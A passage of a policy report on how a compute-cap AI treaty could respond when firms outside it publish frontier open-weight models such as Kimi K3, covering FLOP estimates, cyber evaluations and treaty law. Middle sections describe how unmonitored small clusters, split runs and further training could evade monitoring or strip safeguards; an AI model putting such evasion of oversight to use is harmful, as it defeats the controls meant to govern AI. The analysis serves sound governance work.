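# How a treaty that caps AI training compute can respond when outsiders publish frontier models

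## Compute caps, states outside the treaty, and published weights

A compute cap is a treaty limit on the total number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train one AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a large model takes so many of them that the totals come as powers of ten, and 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. (FLOP/s, with the "per second", measures how fast a machine works, not how much work went into a model. Some proposals limit both.)

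No treaty that caps AI training compute is in force, but researchers and campaigners have written a handful of drafts. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a full agreement article by article and concedes that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. This report calls it the MIRI draft because Scher, Abecassis and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation.

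States that accept a treaty are parties to it, and all other states are non-parties. A problem arises when a firm in a non-party trains a model near or above the cap and publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone, including people in the party states, can then copy the weights, run the model and modify it.

### What the drafts would limit

Most proposals count training compute because it is the best early signal of what a model may be able to do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and gives two reasons for counting compute. More compute tends to bring more capability, so the count works as a first filter for models that need a closer look. Compute also comes from physical chips that inspectors can find, count and withhold, and the supply chain for those chips is concentrated. However,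 the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern that may not always hold. Researchers also disagree about what to count. Some would count only the main training run, while others would add post-training (further training of an existing model) and even inference (running the finished model to get answers or actions).

The MIRI draft has four limits, which MIRI's *Summary* sets out:

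- Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned.
- Post-training above 10^23 FLOP is banned.
- Training above 10^22 FLOP needs approval and monitoring. The developer hands its code, data and estimated FLOP to a technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree.
- Any cluster of chips stronger than 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a monitored facility, meaning a declared data centre where inspectors or devices check what the chips are doing.

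The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Running at half that rate, sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, 10^23 in a little under five months and 10^24 in about four years. So a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not practically break the main ban, but it could reach the post-training limit if it ran for long enough.

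A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and the developers of both have already published the weights. By MIRI's account, about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. Models above the cap would therefore already be freely available when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap deliberately, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and they think a cap set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They also expect that by the time any agreement takes effect, algorithmic progress will have reduced the compute needed for a given capability.

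Other drafts set different compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds four that name a number: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023), and the "pause button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The table also includes an earlier treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023).

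| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence, registration or monitoring above | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities |
| Miotti, treaty text | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
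| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The proposal from Al Ramiah and colleagues is less strict than it appears in the entry. They cite 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, while Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict ban. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are legal but carry extra duties.

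The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, and the drafts also differ in what they forbid. Miotti's treaty text covers the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above its cap, so a citizen of a member state who downloaded a foreign model above the cap would possess it illegally. The MIRI draft applies its numerical limits to training and is meant to let people keep using the AI they already have. Aguirre adds a rule for counting compute that matters for outsiders. When a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which is called distillation, the new model's total includes the compute that went into the other model.

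### Open weights and why publication is final

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a language model as an enormous collection of numbers adjusted by training. American laboratories generally keep the numbers for their best models on private servers, where customers can send questions and receive answers without holding the model. An open-weight developer publishes the numbers. An open-source release would also include enough information and code for outsiders to study how the model was made. An open-weight release can leave outsiders without knowledge of the training data, the development history, and therefore the amount of compute used.

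The release of Kimi K3 set off the 2026 American argument over restricting such models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July (Chang 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). K3 has 2.8 trillion of those adjustable numbers, called parameters, and activates 104 billion at a time. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but fell short of Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5. However, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, independent British testers found its cyber capabilities far behind the frontier, and its mathematics also lagged.

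K3's training probably exceeded the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token (a fragment of a word). With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would reach that limit after about 1.6 trillion tokens, and developers of large models now train on many times that number. If Moonshot used 15 trillion tokens, roughly what it reported for its earlier Kimi K2, the total would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nine times the MIRI limit, slightly below the figure in Al Ramiah and colleagues, and about 1% of Aguirre's. This is a rough estimate, and the true token count may be much higher. The total could also change completely if K3 was distilled from another model. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and the company had not publicly responded as of Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot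 just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. If the officials are right, Aguirre's rule would add Fable's training compute to K3's own.

Nobody can take the release back, because the weights are just a file. K3's file is about 1.4 terabytes and fits on a consumer hard drive. A copy works without Moonshot's servers or permission, and would keep working if Moonshot closed down. Moonshot or Hugging Face, the website that hosts the file, could delete the page, but that would only stop new downloads from it. Existing copies would remain, and no one has a complete list of them.

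Under Miotti's treaty text, each party would rehearse an emergency plan for stopping the spread of a dangerous model. The text's example is withdrawing access to the model's API, the connection through which customers send requests to the developer's machines. This works within minutes for a closed model, but it doesn't stop people who have downloaded published weights from running the model on their own machines. They can also train the model further to remove the developer's safeguards, and licence terms won't stop anyone who is willing to break them.

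A treaty can still exert some control over running the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone would fill eighteen of them, two more than the MIRI draft allows outside a monitored facility. That margin is accidental, however, because Nvidia's H200 computes at the same speed but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of those would hold the weights.

A release can therefore be prevented only before it happens, and the warning is short. Moonshot AI unveiled K3 ten days before publishing it and posted the release date in advance on its *Kimi-K3* (2026) page. The French firm Mistral gave 23 days' notice for its latest large model. A firm in a state outside the treaty does not have to give any notice.

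### What a treaty can demand of a non-party

Under an old and fairly settled rule of international law, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. The rule appears in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the treaty that governs how treaties work, which calls such a state a "third state". Articles 35 to 38 cover how that consent arises and what follows from it.

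Under Article 35, a treaty provision binds a third state only if the parties intended it to and the state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Silence or conduct consistent with the treaty is not enough. Rights are easier to acquire under Article 36, because if the parties meant to offer a benefit to outsiders, an outsider's assent is presumed until it indicates otherwise. Under Article 37, once a third state has accepted an obligation, changing or revoking it requires the consent of the parties and that state, unless they agreed otherwise. Treaty states could therefore ask a government that will not join the whole agreement, with its inspectors and research bans, to accept one clause in writing, such as a promise that its firms will not publish the weights of models trained above the cap.

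Article 38 leaves open one route without any acceptance in writing. A rule that begins in a treaty can become customary international law, which binds states generally, if they follow it widely and do so because they believe the law requires it. The threshold is high. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice declined to hold West Germany to a boundary rule in a convention that it had signed but never ratified, and found that the rule had not hardened into custom either. No state has yet practised a compute cap, so nothing exists for custom to grow from. (France and the United States are not parties to the Vienna Convention itself. That makes little difference here, because the rule on third states is older than the Convention and binds them as custom.)

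A treaty of this kind also does not bind firms directly. It obliges governments, which then have to pass laws. If a company in a non-party state trains a model at ten times the cap and gives it away, the parties may consider the release reckless or hostile, but the company has not breached the treaty, and its government has no treaty duty to stop it.

The MIRI draft is consistent with this rule. Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence or permit its development within their jurisdiction. It does not oblige them to enforce that prohibition on non-signatories, only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Article XII goes further, authorising parties to use trade restrictions, visa bans and, in the extreme case, force against any state or group on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. This is an agreement among the parties about what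 they will tolerate from one another, so it cannot make an act against an outsider lawful if other international law forbids it. Publishing a model trained with somewhat more than 10^24 FLOP would not by itself trigger Article XII, because it would not show an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Three cases

Which outsider published the model matters more than almost anything else about the release, because it determines what leverage the treaty's parties have. There are three main cases.

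**Case A: the United States and China are inside, and a firm in a middle power publishes.** The MIRI draft was written for this situation, with those two countries as the first members of its governing council. France's Mistral is the natural example. It opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral says that it trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure. It also says that more reinforcement learning (post-training that rewards successful attempts) raised the model's score on a test of coding in a terminal from 28% to 41% in the three weeks between preview and release. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Mistral is pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. A cap that held back American and Chinese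 developers would presumably increase that worry and bring Mistral more customers.

How soon a firm like this would matter is uncertain. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold for a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up. Mistral's figures suggest that it has already caught up with at least the Chinese open models in some areas. On one private coding benchmark, it reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 17.3% for K3. But these are the developer's own numbers, and Chinese open models still lead on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which draws on the model's documentation. In 78% of Mistral's blind comparisons between Claude Opus 5.5 and Large 4, graders preferred Claude. It is also unclear whether Large 4 would exceed a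 given cap, since Mistral's documentation does not even include the model's status under the AI Act's 10^25 test.

**Case B: China is outside.** The United States and its allies keep to the cap, and a Chinese firm publishes a model like K3. This case is the closest to the present situation, so most of the evidence on responses comes from the 2026 dispute over Chinese models. China is a nuclear power with a very large economy, several competent laboratories and a government that promotes openness as policy. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". The main weakness the parties could exploit is China's dependence on foreign chips. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

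**Case C: the United States is outside.** China, the Europeans and others accept a cap, and an American firm publishes a model above it. OpenAI and Google already offer open-weight models while keeping their most capable systems closed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is at about five times the MIRI limit. The parties' position is weakest in this case. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, is American, so the United States could threaten the parties' chip supply more easily than they could threaten its own, though the machines that make the chips come from ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing. The parties would also face closed American models stronger than anything published.

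In cases B and C, the MIRI draft could not take effect as written, because its council requires both the United States and China. A smaller group of states could still use its thresholds and articles as a model for an agreement.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A release from outside the treaty can cause trouble because published models are months, rather than years, behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The gap in points is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

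Newer estimates fall on both sides of that figure. Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's current score. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap for Chinese models might widen to nine months, because the US government had tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American laboratories had got better at blocking distillation. At that time, K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The nine-month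 figure is a projection and the 93-day figure is a measurement, so they do not strictly conflict, but officials should not rely heavily on either.

The lag also depends on the skill. Cyber capabilities weigh heavily in judging how dangerous a model is, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. A LessWrong comparison of public and private benchmarks, *how far behind are open models*, concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it noted that poor hosting of open models during private tests may have made the gap look larger than it is. Open models are probably four months behind on public tests and six or seven months behind on harder or more specialised ones.

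These figures all measure the distance to a moving frontier, and a cap would stop that frontier from moving inside the treaty. In case B, if the American laboratories froze at today's level and the Chinese ones kept their pace, the open models would catch up in roughly four to seven months. After that, the strongest model available to anyone would be one that a non-party had published. In case A this would take longer, and in case C it would not happen while American closed models kept advancing.

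Chinese developers might advance more slowly if they owe much of their speed to distilling American models, which several of them deny. A freeze in the United States would then leave them without better models to copy, and they would have to find the next improvements themselves, with fewer chips.

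## Working out what a release has changed

After a release, officials should first estimate how much compute went into the model and how capable it is. They need both estimates because a model trained within the cap can still be dangerous, and exceeding the cap doesn't guarantee a capable model. They should compare the model with the best one that people could download the day before. If that earlier model could do the same things, the release has changed little, however much compute the developer used.

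### Estimating the compute

The rule of thumb behind the earlier figure for Kimi K3 is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per active parameter for each token. The model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to process the token. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

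Only active parameters count in the formula. Most large open models have a mixture-of-experts design, which means they contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through a few of them. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, which is why only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. Using the total instead would overestimate K3's compute by a factor of 27.

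DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to make R1, is a good test of the formula because DeepSeek disclosed both inputs. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, the same figure that *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives for R1, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put R1 at about 4 × 10^24, and R1 had further training on top of V3's. The formula also omits some of the computation that relates each word to the words before it, so its estimates tend to be low, perhaps by 10 to 30%.

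For K3, one input is solid. Tim Rots, an independent programmer, rebuilt the architecture from the paper that Moonshot AI published and counted 104.1 billion active parameters, against 104.2 billion in the paper. The other input is missing. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of the text training data as "Undisclosed", and nobody can read a token count off the weights. The estimate therefore has to borrow one from other models:

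- K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, which Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2* (2025), would put K3 at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.
- SK Telecom, a South Korean company, used only about 8.5 trillion for a model of 688 billion parameters, as *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) records. That would put K3 at 5.3 × 10^24.
- Forty trillion tokens, near the top of what any developer has reported, would put it at 2.5 × 10^25.

K3's main training run took roughly 10^25 FLOP, though the true figure could be anywhere from half to two and a half times that. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the cap. Every value in the range is above the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP and far below a cap of 10^27. Under a cap of 10^25, nobody outside Moonshot could tell whether K3 exceeded it, and officials should admit this before a minister announces a figure.

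Developers of smaller models often disclose more. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 15 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one with about 3 billion active parameters and four training stages that add up to 18.1 trillion tokens. The formula gives these results:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Multiple of a 10^24 cap |
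|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI 80B | 3 billion | 18.1 trillion | 3.3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| Solar Open 2 | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10^23 | 0.9 |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | undisclosed | 5 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 5 to 25 |

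A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed about 7 × 10^24 operations. Large training runs usually reach a quarter to two-fifths of full speed, so the estimate is between 1.7 and 2.8 × 10^24, which roughly agrees with the formula. The hardware method is better when intelligence services know more about a developer's data centre than about its training data.

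### Where the estimate misleads

Distillation can make a model more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Suppose a large "teacher" with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 billion tokens of worked answers, and a developer trains an existing model with 30 billion active parameters on them. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token, so generating the answers takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and training on them takes about as much again. The total is below the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring, yet the smaller model acquires some of the skill that the teacher's developer used perhaps 10^25 FLOP to produce. These quantities are realistic. In early 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. Aguirre's rule would add the teacher's compute to the total, but an official can apply it only after establishing that there was a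 teacher and which model it was. Moonshot faces an accusation that it used distillation to train K3.

Reinforcement learning causes a different error, because most of its compute goes into generating text as the model attempts tasks, and the count of training tokens includes none of this text. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's account of Moonshot's paper, reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (disposable virtual machines in which the model attempts tasks) across training and evaluation, but gives no figure for the compute.

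The compute used for K3's reinforcement learning can still be estimated roughly. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six more, which comes to about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token for K3. If every sandbox hosted one training attempt, an average of 2,400 tokens per attempt would be enough to pass the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Coding agents often write tens of thousands. At 50,000 tokens per attempt, K3's reinforcement learning alone would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft's limit for an entire training run. The true figure may well be lower, because some sandboxes served evaluation and developers discard many attempts, but it is hard to see how it could have stayed under 10^23.

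Developers also leave things out of their descriptions. Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into the model it published. The developer of Solar Open 2 took about 2.3% of its parameters from the previous Solar model, but the new total excludes the compute used to train that earlier model. Developers rarely mention failed or experimental runs. Published company accounts can partly fill these gaps. Epoch AI matched the compute spending reported by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai with the models they released a quarter later. That total spending gives a loose upper limit on the cost of a final training run.

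Even an exact FLOP count would not show how capable a model is, because some models get more out of each unit of compute. Moonshot AI claims that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit as K2's did. The central estimate is that K3 was trained with about three times as much compute as K2. If Moonshot's claim holds, K3 should perform like a model that used K2's design and training methods with about eight times K2's compute.

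### What independent tests found

The most useful public evidence on K3 is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two government bodies published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so a treaty body could plausibly get results as quickly.

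They ran two tests. One was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for every stage, from causing a crash up to running code of its own choosing. K3 scored 32%, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, scored 24%. K3 did not reach the top stage on any flaw, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20.

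The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times out of ten.

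Officials should treat these figures as approximate. With one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, carried no penalty for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate path through it, all of which made the attack easier than a real one. On the other hand, the testers used K3 as Moonshot shipped it, without training it further, so the results show where a malicious user would start. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. (The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. The public versions have them on.)

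In other areas K3 was much closer to the best models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2, one of Artificial Analysis's independent tests, and behind only Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-step office work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak cyber results. This is plausible, since a model can imitate a stronger one's ordinary work without acquiring the abilities that the hardest problems require. But closed developers also train their models specifically for cyber tasks, and Moonshot may have done less of this training.

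This unevenness makes a single composite score a poor basis for a decision. A treaty body should test the capabilities that the treaty exists to control, and include tasks hard enough that the best closed models sometimes fail them. General capability is cheap to test, since the full set of tests behind the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 to run on K3. Biological capability needs separate testing, because refusal rates don't measure how good a model's answers would be. CAISI found only that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models it used for comparison.

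It also helps to run the same tests on each new release. CAISI had assessed Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, before GLM-5.2 and K3, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time. The joint evaluation could therefore show what K3 added beyond the models already freely available: six more steps of the network attack, eight points on ExploitBench, and one complete run.

### How a release weakens the cap

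The simplest way to use a released model is to run it as it is, which people can do from the day of release. The MIRI draft's limits on training do not prevent this, although large models need a lot of memory. The average score understates the risk because attempts are cheap to repeat. At Moonshot's list prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a 100-million-token attempt on the simulated network would cost between $300 and $1,500. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. An attacker who has many weakly defended targets and doesn't mind tripping alarms could accept those odds.

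People can also train the model further. Some will do this to remove the safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Others will add capability. On 28 August, a month after K3's weights came out, the American firm Applied Compute was already offering customers further training of the full model. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how the company had to redesign parts of its systems to cope with K3's size and tested them by training a coding agent from K3.

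Under the MIRI draft, a good deal of this could happen out of sight, because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that developers use 8-bit arithmetic. This halves the times given earlier, which were for the 16-bit arithmetic that many developers still use, so sixteen H100s reach:

- 10^22 FLOP, above which a training run needs approval and monitoring, in 7.3 days
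- 10^23 FLOP, the post-training limit, in about 73 days
- 10^24 FLOP, the main cap, in about two years

Training a model from scratch with 10^23 FLOP produces a weak model by current standards. If the developer starts from K3, the same compute is enough for about 160 billion tokens of further training, on top of the 10^25 FLOP or so that Moonshot has already used. SK Telecom used roughly 300 billion tokens for all of A.X K2's post-training, so 160 billion is enough for serious work. K3 is too large for sixteen H100s to retrain in full, so the owner of such a cluster would have to either train a small set of added parameters on chips with more memory or pick a smaller model. With a model like Solar Open 2, 10^23 FLOP would be enough for about 1.1 trillion tokens.

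An owner without approval would break the rules after about a week, when the run passed 10^22 FLOP, and would pass the post-training limit after 73 days. But no inspector or device would detect either breach. A group with nine such clusters could also copy Moonshot's approach, training a different specialist on each and merging them afterwards. The nine runs would together use 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 73 days without any one of them passing the post-training limit. A treaty can require related runs to be counted together, but there would still be no records from the clusters to count from.

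A limit of 16 chips is sensible when everyone has to train from scratch, but it is much weaker once anyone can download a strong model. This seems to be the most serious technical damage a release does to the MIRI draft, because it affects the monitoring as well as the cap.

Finally, a release helps other developers build the next model. Developers of closed models can watch for customers who query a model in bulk and cut them off. With published weights, anyone can generate as many answers as their chips allow and train on them unobserved. Developers also reuse each other's published methods. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3's methods for compressing attention and balancing the load between experts come from DeepSeek's papers. Moonshot also released its own software, which saves other teams much of the engineering.

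*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a model, built by November 2026, that uses Moonshot's two main architectural methods, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, along with DeepSeek-V3's way of routing tokens. Training it took about a third of the compute allowed under the MIRI draft's cap, so a developer in a party state could do the same with approval. If Moonshot's claim of a 2.5-fold gain is right, anyone who copies K3's methods can use 10^24 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that would have taken 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP with K2's methods. Models trained under the same cap would therefore become stronger. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and would restrict research on training methods, but the restriction binds researchers in party states and cannot stop researchers elsewhere from publishing their methods online.

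A published model can also help with AI research. Moonshot had K3 rewrite one of DeepSeek's core attention programs, and the new version took 55% less time to run. The same chips can therefore finish the work sooner, although the FLOP count stays the same.

Outsiders cannot copy everything. Rots's reconstruction reproduces K3's design almost exactly, but he could not train the full model or match any of its scores, because Moonshot's data and in-house tests are not public. The paper also leaves nine settings unspecified. The methods are most useful to a rival with its own data and thousands of chips, while small groups gain more from the weights.

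### Classifying the release

An official can use a compute estimate and test results to put the release into one of three classes. "Near" means within about a factor of three of the cap, which is roughly the error in a compute estimate when the developer hides its token count.

| Class | How to recognise it | Example under a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cap but unexpectedly capable | Compute under the cap, with test results level with models well over it | Solar Open 2, if its developer's claims hold |
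| Near the cap | Compute within a factor of three, with results ordinary for that amount | A.X K2 |
| Far above the cap | Even the low end of the estimate is several times the cap | Kimi K3 |

A model's class depends on the cap it is compared with. K3's training compute is far above the MIRI draft's limit, near a limit of 10^25, and well below Aguirre's 10^27.

A capable model below the cap is the most awkward case for the treaty, because the treaty would not forbid training it. Developers in party states could lawfully train the same thing with approval, and the cap no longer separates the models that worry the parties from the ones that don't. Before concluding this, an official should check for distillation, which would make the low compute figure misleading, and look at how broad the results are. Solar Open 2's developer claims that the model essentially matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which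 is more than six times its size, on a benchmark of Korean office work. But the developer was aiming at this task, and the previous Solar model scored 3.4 on the benchmark against the new one's 86.8. That looks more like targeted training than a general advance. Independent testers would need to find similar results across several fields before the parties decided that their cap had failed.

A release near the cap usually leaves the treaty's purpose intact, because it gives people roughly what an approved project inside the treaty could have produced. Arguing over whether the total was 0.9 or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP is a waste of effort when the formula may be 30% out. The parties should still test the model, since it may be good at something dangerous. They should also count these releases, because a series of ordinary ones can make freely available models more capable without any single release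 attracting attention.

When a release is far above the cap, how much the treaty can still achieve depends on its purpose. If the parties wanted to keep certain capabilities out of general circulation, they have failed for any capability that tests show the model has. If they wanted to prevent superintelligence, as in the MIRI draft, most of the purpose survives. K3 could not fully exploit any of 41 known browser flaws, and the cap would still stop developers in party states from training something much stronger. But the parties have less time, because the outsider and everyone else will start their next models from a more advanced point.

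The class describes the model only as it was on the day of the tests. Applied Compute took only a month to begin selling further training of K3, and an unmonitored cluster can reach the post-training limit in 73 days. An official should therefore repeat the tests after one month and again after three, on both the original model and the strongest published modified versions.

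## Judging whether a release was meant to undermine the treaty

Once officials know what a release has changed, ministers will ask whether the publisher meant to harm the treaty. The publisher's intent affects what it is likely to do next. A firm that publishes weights to win customers may stop when it finds a better way to win them, but a government that wants the treaty to collapse will keep looking for ways to attack it.

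### Stedman's spoilers

The best-known account of actors who wreck agreements comes from research on civil wars. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), the American political scientist Stephen Stedman defined spoilers as leaders or factions who see a negotiated peace as a threat to their power, beliefs or interests and use violence to stop it. He distinguished three types by what they want, and matched each with a response:

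- Limited spoilers have specific demands, such as recognition, security or a share of power. Inducement, which means meeting some of those demands, can bring them in.
- Greedy spoilers want more when the costs and risks are low, and less when they are high. Concessions alone tend to raise their demands, so Stedman recommended socialisation: setting standards of behaviour and consistently rewarding or punishing the spoiler until it keeps to them.
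- Total spoilers want complete power and will not compromise. They need coercion, either by force or by making clear that the agreement will go ahead without them.

Inducement worked in Mozambique in the early 1990s, when money and recognition helped turn the rebel movement Renamo into a political party. It failed in Angola, where the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi went back to war after losing the 1992 election. In Cambodia, the United Nations held the 1993 election without the Khmer Rouge, who had refused to take part.

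Stedman also distinguished inside spoilers, who sign an agreement and then cheat, from outside spoilers, who attack it openly. A non-party that publishes a model is outside the agreement by definition. However, a party could secretly fund a foreign firm to publish a model that its own firms may not, which would make that party an inside spoiler.

The three types of spoiler describe a publishing state's possible aims fairly well. A government that wants more AI chips or a seat on the treaty's council resembles a limited spoiler, and one that demands more after every concession resembles a greedy one. A government that sees any cap as a plan to keep it in second place, and would accept no cap, is close to a total spoiler.

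Other parts of the theory don't fit model releases well. Stedman's spoilers use violence, whereas publishing a model is peaceful and, for a non-party, usually lawful. A settlement stops the harm from a rebel army because the army has to keep fighting to do damage, but a publisher does the damage with one upload, so a settlement can affect only its next model. The firm and its government may also have different motives, so officials have to assess both.

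Some critics object to the label "spoiler". Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Challenges to Peacebuilding*, point out that supporters of a peace process decide who counts as a spoiler, and can use the word to dismiss reasonable objections. This is a bigger problem for a compute treaty than for most civil wars, because the treaty's parties, rather than a neutral mediator, would be judging a commercial and military rival.

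Greenhill and Major (2007) argue in *The Perils of Profiling* that observers can rarely identify a spoiler's type in advance, and that the balance of power between the sides matters more. The same faction may seem to have limited goals when it is weak and total goals when it is strong. Officials should take this seriously, since they can usually learn what an outsider stands to gain more easily than what it wants.

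### Why a cap rewards staying outside

Once a cap stops the leading laboratories from advancing, an outside developer a few months behind will soon overtake them by continuing at its old pace. Customers who need the best model will then go to that developer, even though it hasn't changed its plans.

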